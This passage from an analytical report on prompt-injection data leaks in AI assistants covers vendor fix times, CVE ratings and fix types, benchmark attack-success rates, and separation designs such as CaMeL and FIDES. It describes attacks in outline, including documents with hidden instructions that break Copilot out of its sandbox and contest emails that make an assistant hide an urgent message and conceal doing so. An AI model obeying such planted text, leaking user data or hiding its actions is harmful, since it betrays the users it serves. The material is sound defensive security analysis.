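| ChatMate, Microsoft 365 Copilot | February 2026 | April 2026 | 32–88 | 8.8 | Exit closed |
| ReLeak, sandbox | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28–50 | 8.6 | Exit closed, probably |
| ReLeak, documents | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83–105 | Record not yet public | Exit closed, probably |
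| ReLeak, images | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87–109 | Record not yet public | Exit closed, probably |

The median fix in this list took about three months. Many security researchers give a vendor 90 days before they publish, and at least four of these fixes took longer. Harper, who reported the dates for Reprompt in *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed*, thought 135 days was a long time to leave such a flaw open. Infosecurity Magazine described Microsoft's reaction to ReLeak as prompt, although two of the three fixes took between 83 and 109 days.

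Except for the macOS app and perhaps GitHub's editor add-on, these products run mainly on the vendor's servers, so the vendor could deploy a fix without waiting for customers to install anything. The vendors probably spent the time working out a repair that didn't break the product. Microsoft's first fix for EchoLeak, in April 2025, was incomplete.

Rubrik, a data-security company, produced a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot with an attack called ChatMate. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*, a Japanese account of a November 2026 company briefing, describes how the attack works. The victim uploads an ordinary-looking document with hidden instructions, and Copilot then breaks out of the sandbox where it runs its own programs. The attacker can question the victim's Copilot from another screen, while the victim sees only a harmless answer about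 the document.

The sandbox had no internet connection, but the machines it ran on did. Ori Lahav, the Rubrik researcher who presented the work, attributed the flaw to the sandbox exposing more than it needed to. Microsoft paid Rubrik $48,000 and repaired the flaw in April. By 20 August, Cato had reported another way out of the same sandbox.

These intervals are only a rough guide to how long users were at risk. A flaw may have existed for months before anyone reported it. On the other hand, Microsoft added its first protections against CoSnitch in February 2026, six months before the date in the table, so the leak was probably harder to produce for much of that interval.

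Microsoft received the CoSnitch report before it had fixed Reprompt, an attack that worked in much the same way. It fixed Reprompt in January but took another seven months to finish fixing CoSnitch. According to Varonis, Copilot had described an old way of running prompts automatically and listed the protections that it said had disabled it, but the method still worked when the researchers tried it.

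Publicity seems to speed up fixes. Slack patched its assistant on the day PromptArmor published its findings, one day after calling the evidence insufficient. OpenAI had declined to change how ChatGPT displayed images, then introduced its link check within weeks of Rehberger's public demonstration in December 2023. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and either company may already have been working on a fix. Publishing before a fix also tells attackers about a leak that still works.

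The table omits reports that had not led to a complete fix by the last public account, including those on HuggingChat, Atlassian's Rovo, Grok and the upload route from Claude's sandbox. This makes vendors look faster than they are. If all four fixes took longer than the median, the median would rise from about 93 days to a little over 100.

### Reports that vendors turned down

Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* dates the first report of ChatGPT's image leak to 9 April 2023 and records OpenAI's decision as "won't fix". Rehberger considered the leak, in effect, a high-severity flaw. He thanked Microsoft, Anthropic and Zapier, the maker of one of the plugins he had attacked, for dealing with their flaws, and hoped their example would persuade OpenAI to do the same.

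OpenAI's reason was that displaying images was a feature. Microsoft and Anthropic had the same feature but decided within months to limit it.

OpenAI closed Rehberger's 2024 report on planted memories because it classed the problem as one of model safety rather than security. Model safety usually concerns a model saying or doing something undesirable, while security concerns attackers. Anthropic at first gave the same reason for closing his report on Claude's sandbox. Both reports described a model misbehaving because an outsider had told it to, so they fit either category. The category matters because once a vendor has closed a report, the researcher has no fix to wait for.

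OpenAI's position was reasonable given the facts it had. The first memory report showed false notes but no stolen data. Weeks later, Rehberger added a way to send data out, and OpenAI closed that channel.

Microsoft at first gave a low rating to the invisible characters in Copilot's links, and Google did the same for planted memories in Gemini. Each company rated one part of an attack accurately but underestimated how useful that part would be once someone found the rest. Varonis makes a similar point about SearchLeak, whose three flaws might each have seemed manageable alone.

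Vendors could instead rate a flaw on the assumption that someone will find the missing part of the attack. This would produce more alarms, some of them false, but assistants keep gaining new abilities and the assumption has often proved correct. At the very least, a vendor could review its closed reports whenever it gives an assistant a new way to read outside text or send data out.

Slack misunderstood the report, replying that it intended members to be able to search public channels. PromptArmor nevertheless praised Slack's security team for replying quickly and trying to understand the issue, and attributed the confusion to the novelty of prompt injection. On 15 August, PromptArmor had told Slack that it intended to publish so that companies could switch off Slack AI's access to uploaded files in the meantime.

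Hugging Face never answered the report on HuggingChat's image leak, so outsiders can't tell whether it disputed the report, was working on it or had missed it. PromptArmor recommended that HuggingChat ask before loading an outside image and show the image's full address when it asks. Anthropic's "Show Image" button did not show the full address.

### Four ratings for SearchLeak

SearchLeak received four severity ratings within two weeks. Microsoft's official record, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw "Critical" on Microsoft's own scale and also gives it a CVSS score of 6.5, which is medium. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) compares these ratings with the 7.5 from the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Varonis mentioned only the "Critical" label. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can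 be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reported "10/10 critical", apparently by turning the label into a score.

The gap between 6.5 and 7.5 comes from one question, whether the victim has to do anything. For a flaw like this one, version 3.1 of CVSS adds a number for impact to a number for how easy the attack is, and rounds the total up to one decimal place. Both Microsoft and the NVD rated the loss of confidentiality as high and everything else as unaffected, which gives an impact of 3.60. They also agreed that the attack was simple, worked over a network and needed no account. The second number is then

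8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × U,

where U is 0.62 if the victim must take part and 0.85 if not. Microsoft counted the click and got 2.84, for a total of 6.5. The NVD answered "none" and got 3.89, for a total of 7.5.

Microsoft's assessment of SearchLeak is better than the NVD's, because the attack did nothing until the victim clicked a link. The NVD's assessment also led it to give SearchLeak the same 7.5 as EchoLeak, which needed no click. Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5 and EchoLeak 9.3. One score is below the NVD's and the other is well above it, so there is little sign here that Microsoft plays down its own flaws.

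The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* disputes that the NVD ever rated the flaw 7.5, and says the NVD entry shows 6.5, the same as Microsoft's rating. According to the change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a copy of the entry on a vulnerability-tracking site, the NVD imported Microsoft's rating on 4 June and added its own on 8 June. Both numbers therefore appeared in the entry, which explains the disagreement.

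The same copy includes an alert for a public SearchLeak exploit on GitHub. The only repository it lists is, by its own description, an archive of technology newsletters, which had presumably mentioned the flaw. A company that uses such alerts to decide which flaws to deal with first would be responding to a news summary rather than evidence of an exploit.

### What customers learn from a CVE record

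Microsoft says it published the SearchLeak record "to provide further transparency", since it had already fixed the flaw and customers did not need to do anything. By contrast, public accounts of most of the leaks from ChatGPT, Claude and Slack AI include neither a CVE number nor a severity score from the vendor.

The vulnerability record for SearchLeak describes it in one sentence, as a command injection that lets an attacker disclose information over a network. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) reproduce records that describe two other Copilot flaws in the same words. CVE-2026-42827 also has the same severity score as SearchLeak and the same rating on every factor used to calculate it. A fourth flaw, described in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026), concerns output that Copilot passes to another component and has a score of 7.5.

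A customer can't tell from these records whether data left through a picture, a document or a sandbox. Some may cover leaks that researchers have described elsewhere. Microsoft published the first record on 19 March 2026, two weeks after it reported fixing Rehberger's font leak. The two may be the same flaw, but the record doesn't confirm it. The public knows almost nothing about any leak that doesn't match a researcher's account.

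The records give a clue about timing because they show when Microsoft reserved each number. It reserved CVE-2026-24299 on 21 January and published it 57 days later. For CVE-2026-26164, the gap was 85 days. If Microsoft reserves a number when it accepts a report, these intervals are close to the times in the table, and nobody outside Microsoft chose which flaws to include. According to TechRadar, CoSnitch is CVE-2026-24301, two numbers after CVE-2026-24299, so Microsoft had probably accepted that report in January too, unless it reserves numbers in blocks.

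### Which kind of fix vendors chose

Vendors have five main ways to respond to a leak: block the route the data takes out, limit a feature, filter incoming content, ask the user for approval, or train the model to refuse. The next table counts 31 repairs, including those without a known reporting date.

| Kind of fix | Repairs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Closing or narrowing an exit | Bing Chat; Azure AI Playground; Google's Generative AI Studio; Bard; Amazon Q; GitHub Copilot Chat (2024 and 2025); ChatGPT's website, macOS app, ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and sandbox lookups; Microsoft 365 Copilot's EchoLeak, font leak, ChatMate and three ReLeak routes | 18 |
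| Limiting a feature | Claude's following of links in fetched pages; ChatGPT's use of memory after a connector | 2 |
| Filtering input | Bing Chat's block on pages from GitHub's hosting service | 1 |
| Filtering input or training, unclear which | Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory | 1 |
| Asking the user | Claude's "Show Image" button | 1 |
| Training alone | None | 0 |
| Not published | Slack AI; Reprompt; SearchLeak; CoSnitch; Gemini's calendar leak; Claude's iPhone app; hidden text in links to Claude; the consumer Copilot's memory | 8 |

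The fixes for five of the 18 exits are inferred. Rehberger guessed at Google's change to Bard, outsiders reconstructed the EchoLeak repair, and Microsoft hasn't described its changes for ReLeak, though it issued a separate number for each exit. Even without those five, closing an exit is by far the most common known fix.

Vendors have good reasons to prefer fixed rules to training the model. A programmer can write a rule against loading pictures from unknown sites, test it in an afternoon and be fairly sure it will keep working. Training takes longer, and a model that has learnt to refuse the instructions in one email may follow a reworded version.

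Of the 18 repairs that closed an exit, 11 were to ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot, and two were to GitHub Copilot Chat. Researchers examine these products more closely than most, so other assistants may have just as many exits that nobody has looked for and that vendors still need to close.

The count probably understates how often vendors used training and filtering. Outsiders can see that a chat window no longer displays images, but they can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. Vendors also frequently retrain their models without linking the changes to particular reports, and this retraining may be why Rehberger's first memory attack on ChatGPT stopped working in July 2024.

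### What the general defences cost users

Microsoft and OpenAI have also published the general approach behind their fixes. Microsoft's approach, described in July 2025, combines filters with fixed rules. Users mostly don't notice these, apart from an occasional missing link or picture.

The best protection against an email like Aim's would be the setting that keeps outside email from Copilot, but Microsoft left it off. Turning it on would deprive a sales team of summaries of its customers' emails, and Microsoft has evidently decided that most companies would rather keep the summaries. Slack made a similar choice when it let administrators restrict Slack AI's use of files but left the feature on.

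OpenAI's 2026 link policy, which checks links against a public index, affects a narrower set of tasks. It works well for news articles and shop pages, but the links people receive by email, such as a parcel-tracking page, a hotel booking or an invitation to a shared document, are often unique to them and should not appear in any public index. Users have to supply such links themselves or approve a request. An assistant connected to a mailbox will encounter these links constantly, and if it asks for approval too often, people will approve by habit and the policy will protect them much less.

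Anthropic advised users to watch Claude while it works, which takes up the attention they hoped to save by using an assistant. It later banned Claude from following links inside fetched pages. The ban is more dependable than the advice, but it makes Claude's research worse.

Varonis asks vendors to apply safeguards to follow-up requests as well as to the first. After SearchLeak, it also recommended that software clean an answer as the browser displays it. Both measures would probably cause users no more than a slight delay.

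### Who supplies the evidence

The vendor usually writes the CVE record, decides when to publish it and says whether anyone has exploited the flaw. The company that found the leak usually provides the timeline and explains how the leak worked, and it often sells protection against such leaks.

Security vendors' commercial interest can shape their research from the start. Adir Gruss of Aim told Fortune (2025) that his team looked for a flaw in Copilot to develop guardrails against it. In its CoSnitch report, Varonis advises companies to check whether their monitoring tools would detect odd behavior by Copilot, warns that most would not, and ends by offering a demonstration of its own product. The warning may well be right, but Varonis doesn't say which tools it tried.

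The dates are probably the most reliable part of these accounts, because the vendor could easily contradict a false one. Severity claims call for more caution. Varonis quoted Microsoft's "Critical" label for SearchLeak but left out the score of 6.5, and news sites repeat whichever figure they receive. The Next Web also reported three Copilot disclosures in six months, each defeating the previous fix. But EchoLeak and SearchLeak became public a year apart, and Reprompt, which came between them, affected a different product.

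Vendors and researchers also share an interest in announcing a leak once it is safely fixed. Microsoft finished the CoSnitch repair on 18 August 2026, and Varonis published the same day and thanked Microsoft for its cooperation. The EchoLeak record and Aim's research also appeared together. This timing protects users, but it also means that the two sides have settled their disagreements before the public hears of them. The public learnt about Slack's doubts only because PromptArmor published its correspondence.

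Flaws that vendors find themselves rarely become public. OpenAI had already identified the sandbox problem that Check Point Research reported, but the public knows about it only because outsiders found it too. Vendors may well have fixed other leaks in a day or two without telling anyone, and those fixes would be missing from any list of response times.

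## Tests of whether models resist planted instructions

A demonstration proves that a model followed a planted instruction at least once. To measure how often models do this, and whether newer ones do it less, testers have to attack each model many times and count the failed attacks too. AI companies now publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Gray Swan, a security company, also measures these rates across many companies' models.

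Attackers succeed more often when they get more attempts or can rewrite failed attacks instead of replaying old ones. The measured success rate can also change a great deal depending on whether a company tests the model alone or with filters running around it.

### What recent models score

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026. The card compares several models on a Gray Swan benchmark. According to *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (The Space Lab, 2026), the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, in which the model writes code, uses tools or operates a graphical interface. The set of attacks is fixed. Each score is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and the scores appear to be for models without extra safeguards.

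| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | – | 20.8% |

The success rate of planted instructions fell by more than half between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but barely changed between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model therefore isn't reliably more resistant.

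Later in 2026, Gray Swan began publishing its own results for many models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and against Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic's models, which by then included Opus 5.5, were close behind. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model, succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time. These figures don't show whether Argon is better or worse than Opus 5 was in July, because the change log of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* refers to a version 2.0 of the benchmark, which may contain different attacks.

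OpenAI publishes a different measure, the percentage of attacks a model resists. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. The indirect figure is the one that matters for data leaks, and it means about one attack in 35 succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same kind of gap in an earlier model, which resisted attacks typed into the chat better than those that arrived through tools and outside content.

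Safeguards around the model can lower these rates further. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.70 per cent of the time against the model alone. None succeeded in 129 scenarios with safeguards that check what Claude reads and review risky actions before Claude carries them out. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its title from this result. But if each scenario counts as one trial, attacks with a true success rate of 2.3 per cent would still fail in all 129 scenarios about one time in twenty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a related warning about the company's alignment tests, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

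Resistance also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment with no safeguards. In a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and by the 200th attempt attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases. Safeguards reduced that to 57.1 per cent. In a coding test of the later Opus 4.8, an adaptive automated attacker succeeded on 7.03 per cent of single attempts, or 2.09 per cent with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The rates alone don't show whether Opus 4.8 was less resistant than Opus 4.6 or faced a stronger attacker.

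### A contest with 272,000 attempts

The largest of these tests whose design is public is a contest that Gray Swan ran with government AI institutes and several AI companies. In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, for prizes totalling $40,000 (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The models were a generation older than those in the table above, and most ran with extended reasoning switched off.

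In each scenario, the model had an ordinary task, and the contestant wrote one piece of the outside text the model would read. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The contestant, writing as the sender of a marketing email, had to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. An attempt succeeded only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. The organizers hid the models' names so that contestants couldn't choose a famous target.

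Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Contestants had an advantage over real attackers because they could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Aim's researchers, by contrast, could not see their victims' chats when they wrote the EchoLeak email. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound on what an attacker could do in a single turn.

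The requirement to hide the harm, however, makes the success rates understate how often a model would leak data. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and concealed it in about 53 per cent of those, which gives the 8.5 per cent success rate. Opus 4.5 concealed the action only 24 per cent of the time, so it must have taken the action in roughly 2 per cent of attempts. Stolen data is gone whether or not the answer looks normal, so the 2 per cent is the better guide to how often such a model would leak.

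The contest is also relevant to OpenAI's hope that a sufficiently intelligent model could resist manipulation better than a person. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a test of difficult science questions and how often contestants succeeded against it. With 13 models, that link could easily have been chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, an open model, both scored about 85 per cent on the questions, but contestants succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. Among Anthropic's three models, the more capable ones resisted better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that resistance depends more on how a company trains its models than on the models' general ability.

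They then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while those that had worked on the weakest models almost never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attack that works on the most resistant model will therefore probably work on most of its competitors.

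Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's authors, and all three companies had models in the contest. Gray Swan gives each participating company the contestants' attacks on its own models. The companies can train on these attacks, which is sensible but makes later scores harder to interpret, because a model may do better on Gray Swan's next benchmark partly from having learnt what Gray Swan's contestants tend to write.

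Gray Swan has since repeated the contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a public bug bounty on agents as companies sell them. The bounty could produce the first broad figures for complete products, including their link filters and browser rules.

### One attempt and many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

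1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1 per cent success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. The risk is meaningful because, at that rate, a hundred attempts have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, and the published rates show how far off the formula is. The first two rows for Opus 4.5 below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

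| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

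In every row, the formula predicts a higher attack success rate than was measured. For Opus 4.5, the gap grows from under 5 percentage points at ten attempts to about 36 at a hundred. This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Whenever the probability of success varies between scenarios, the formula overstates the average chance of at least one success. Suppose attacks succeed half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 5 per cent, so the formula predicts near-certain success after a hundred attempts. But attackers would succeed almost at once in the one scenario and never in the rest, so the measured rate would stay at 10 per cent.

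The contest fits this pattern. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt, the formula predicts that about 30 of the 37 scenarios would be broken, but only 13 were. The comparison is rough because contestants did not spread their attempts evenly.

This is good news only for people whose use of an assistant resembles the scenarios in which models resisted, and users cannot tell whether theirs does.

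The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from one attempt to the next and ignores where the attempts take place. An attacker can open their own Copilot or ChatGPT account, try hundreds of wordings on it and send the victim only the one that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the more resistant models, at least half succeeded again. A victim who receives a tested email therefore faces roughly a 50 per cent risk, even if the average attempt succeeds only 0.5 per cent of the time.

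The low rate still matters because an attacker needs many attempts to find one that works, on average 200 at 0.5 per cent and 500 at 0.2 per cent. That would discourage many people, but much less if software does the searching, as it did for Cato. Vendors could also look for accounts that plant hundreds of similar instructions for their own assistant to read, since few ordinary users would do that.

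### Attackers who adapt

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes tests built around data theft. The attacker does not know what the user has said to the assistant, so the planted text has to extract private information from any conversation it might enter. This is harder than getting a model to take a single known action, and closer to EchoLeak than the contest was.

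Google uses software to write the attacks. In one method, an attacking model proposes a text, receives a probability score from the system under attack, and uses the score to improve its next proposal. An outsider attacking a finished product would not normally get such a score, so in this respect Google's attacker is stronger than a real one. Another method, which requires no knowledge of how the model works, generates many candidate texts, discards the ones that fail and develops the promising ones.

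SecurityWeek reports that the second method succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario and 53.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5. Between the two versions, Google trained the model on realistic scenarios containing automatically generated attacks, so that it would ignore the planted text and do what the user asked. Google DeepMind (2025) says the training did not significantly affect performance on normal tasks.

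Google called Gemini 2.5 more secure than any earlier Gemini family, but Gemini 2.5 Pro later came last in the contest. When Gray Swan replayed recorded attacks, 45 per cent succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro. By late 2026, two Gemini 4 models had the best scores on Gray Swan's tracker. This is probably the clearest record of one company's models becoming more resistant, although no single test covers all four generations.

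Google also tried several defences from other researchers. According to SecurityBrief, they worked well against basic attacks and less well against attacks that adapted to them. Dziemian and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly found that adaptive attacks easily got past defences whose developers had reported an attack success rate of zero.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a 2026 study of small models in which stock attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time, while attackers who could adapt over about 250 tries succeeded up to 10 per cent of the time. Training on a larger collection of attacks made the agents easier to hijack. Zorz's explanation is that a large collection may contain the same attack thousands of times, so the extra practice teaches the model little.

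OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained through self-play, in which the attacking model improves by competing with the models it attacks. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models scored so well on the commonly used tests that the tests could no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. A model that has trained against GPT-Red should resist the kinds of attacks GPT-Red finds. The public contests are a better test of whether it also resists attacks written by a patient person.

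PromptArmor, which found the Slack AI leak, tests data theft and other harms during long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark. It claims successful attacks on models from every provider. It also calls *FrontierBreach* the only known benchmark on which attacks have beaten Gemini 4 Carbon, which conflicts with the 2.5 per cent attack success rate that Gray Swan reports for the same model. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in high success rates because it sells security services, while the companies that make the models have an interest in low ones.

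### Which leaks better restraint would have stopped

These tests measure only how often a model obeys instructions in text that it should treat as someone else's. Some leaks from live products depended on that failure, but others hardly did.

| Leak | How the instruction reached the model | Could model restraint have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, ReLeak | An outsider's email | Yes, if the model went by the sender and ignored the wording |
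| Slack AI, Gemini's calendar leak | A public message, a calendar invitation | Yes, on the same condition |
| Reprompt, SearchLeak | A link whose text the software submitted for the user | Hardly, though it could have cut Reprompt short |
| Name lookups from ChatGPT's sandbox | A prompt the user pasted in, or a custom GPT | Hardly |
| Poisoned memory | A note that the software added to later chats | Mainly at the moment of saving |

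In the first two groups, a model that never obeyed outside text would have prevented the leak even if every route for sending data out had been open. But the attackers all used stronger attempts than the average one. Radware reworked its ShadowLeak email until it succeeded in every repeated test, and Copilot refused ReLeak's blunt wording before accepting a version in business language. A model with a 0.5 per cent failure rate would have slowed this work and might have defeated researchers with less time.

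Gray Swan's benchmark puts the attack in a file, a web page or a tool's output. A model that resisted every attack in it would have been better protected against Reprompt's later instructions, which came from web pages, but not against the first, which arrived as the user's own message. A model could still refuse that message because it looked suspicious, but a model that often treats its user's requests as suspicious is tiresome to use. Like Reprompt, the leak from ChatGPT's sandbox didn't begin with fetched text.

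Memory falls between these groups. Pulipaka and colleagues' tests suggest that restraint matters most when the assistant reads a stranger's document, before it saves a note.

Blocking the routes by which data can leave an assistant doesn't stop attacks that send no data out. An assistant can still hide an email about a deadline, as in the contest, or give bad medical advice based on a false note, as in Radware's test of ChatGPT's memory. Protection against these attacks has to come from the model or from keeping untrusted text away from it.

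### Separating the stranger's text from the decisions

Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from influencing what it does next. Two such designs are CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, and FIDES, by Microsoft.

For example, when Anna asks about the office move, one model sees only her question and writes a plan to search the mailbox for messages about the move, summarise them and show her the summary. A second model reads the messages, including the stranger's, but can't use any tools or change the plan. Ordinary software carries out the steps and labels each piece of data with its source. Before sending anything out, the software checks the labels against fixed rules, such as one that forbids putting payroll figures in a web address.

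The stranger can still mislead the second model, so Anna might get a summary with the wrong moving date. But the stranger can't add a step that sends out the payroll, because the model that chooses the steps never reads the email. Tracking data in this way is called information flow control, and PYMNTS writes that FIDES uses it to prevent indirect prompt injection "deterministically", meaning by rules that give the same result every time. The rules guarantee only what people wrote into them, so the software would let the payroll file be sent out if nobody had marked it as confidential.

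Designs like FIDES have trouble with tasks that depend on what the outside text says, which include much office work. If Anna asks her assistant to do whatever the removal firm's email requests, the first model can't plan the steps without knowing what the email contains. The software must refuse, ask Anna to approve each step, or let the email influence the plan and give up the protection. PYMNTS doesn't report how many tasks FIDES can no longer complete, which a customer would need to know as much as how many attacks it stops.

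A strict defence can prevent agents from finishing many of their users' tasks. In the study that Zorz describes, agents could finish only 16.19 per cent of tasks with one filter in place. FIDES is a separation design rather than a filter, so this figure isn't direct evidence about it. The figure does explain why vendors like training, which according to Google barely reduces the number of tasks agents finish, although it offers no guarantee of protection.

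### How much weight restraint can bear

One reason to rely more on models' own resistance to planted instructions is that it has improved quickly. On the same benchmark, the rate at which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 to 2.0 per cent between one Anthropic Opus model and its successor. Anthropic says that Opus 5's largest gain in its tests of agents was in resisting planted instructions. Google's models have improved similarly over a longer period. Resistance by the model also works where other defences cannot. An assistant that answers email must be able to send information out, and no fixed rule can tell a helpful reply to a supplier from a harmful one if both go to the same address. Someone or something has to judge the content, and users who are asked to approve every reply soon do so by habit.

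Most people who plant instructions on web pages today are pranksters, marketers and annoyed site owners who use familiar phrases. A model that ignores those phrases stops nearly all current attempts, with no downside for the user.

The opposing argument is that a security boundary has to hold against someone who knows where it is and has time to test it. A 2 per cent failure rate is an average over attacks that other people wrote, and an attacker needs only one that works. Nobody can inspect a model to confirm that it will refuse, whereas anyone can inspect a Content Security Policy. Anthropic's report of zero successes in 129 scenarios is evidence only about those scenarios and the attacks used in them. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

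Cisco reached a similar conclusion from tests of 15 models from five companies. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 3.6 per cent of single prompts and 16.2 per cent of longer conversations. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.7 and 24.7 per cent. Cisco argues that if no model withstands repeated attacks, "the security perimeter has to move outside the model". Its testers typed their attacks directly, so the rates don't carry over to planted text, which a model often reads only once. But the Reprompt attack did resemble a longer conversation, because each page Copilot fetched contained the next instruction.

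The benefit of a model that better resists planted instructions depends on the attacker's skill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistants in a large company read 5,000 outside messages a day, and one message in 10,000 contains a planted instruction. That is about 180 attacks a year. If the instructions are clumsy and the model obeys 2 per cent of them, three or four attacks succeed each year. If the model improves to 0.2 per cent, the company can expect one success in about three years. But if a competent attacker has tested each email beforehand and half of them work, about 90 succeed each year. Better resistance reduces losses from clumsy attacks tenfold, but against a competent attacker it mostly lengthens the preparation needed. Blocking a route by which data can leave stops leaks through that route in both cases.

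The safeguards in the system cards run outside the model, but Anthropic's probes and classifier still judge what a text means, as Microsoft's injection classifier did when it let Aim's email through. An attacker can test wordings against them just as they can against the model. Alongside its training and classifiers, Google lists rules that clean the Markdown in Gemini's answers and remove suspicious links, which apply even after the model has been fooled. Judging by the published test results, even the companies with the most resistant models have good reason to keep such rules.
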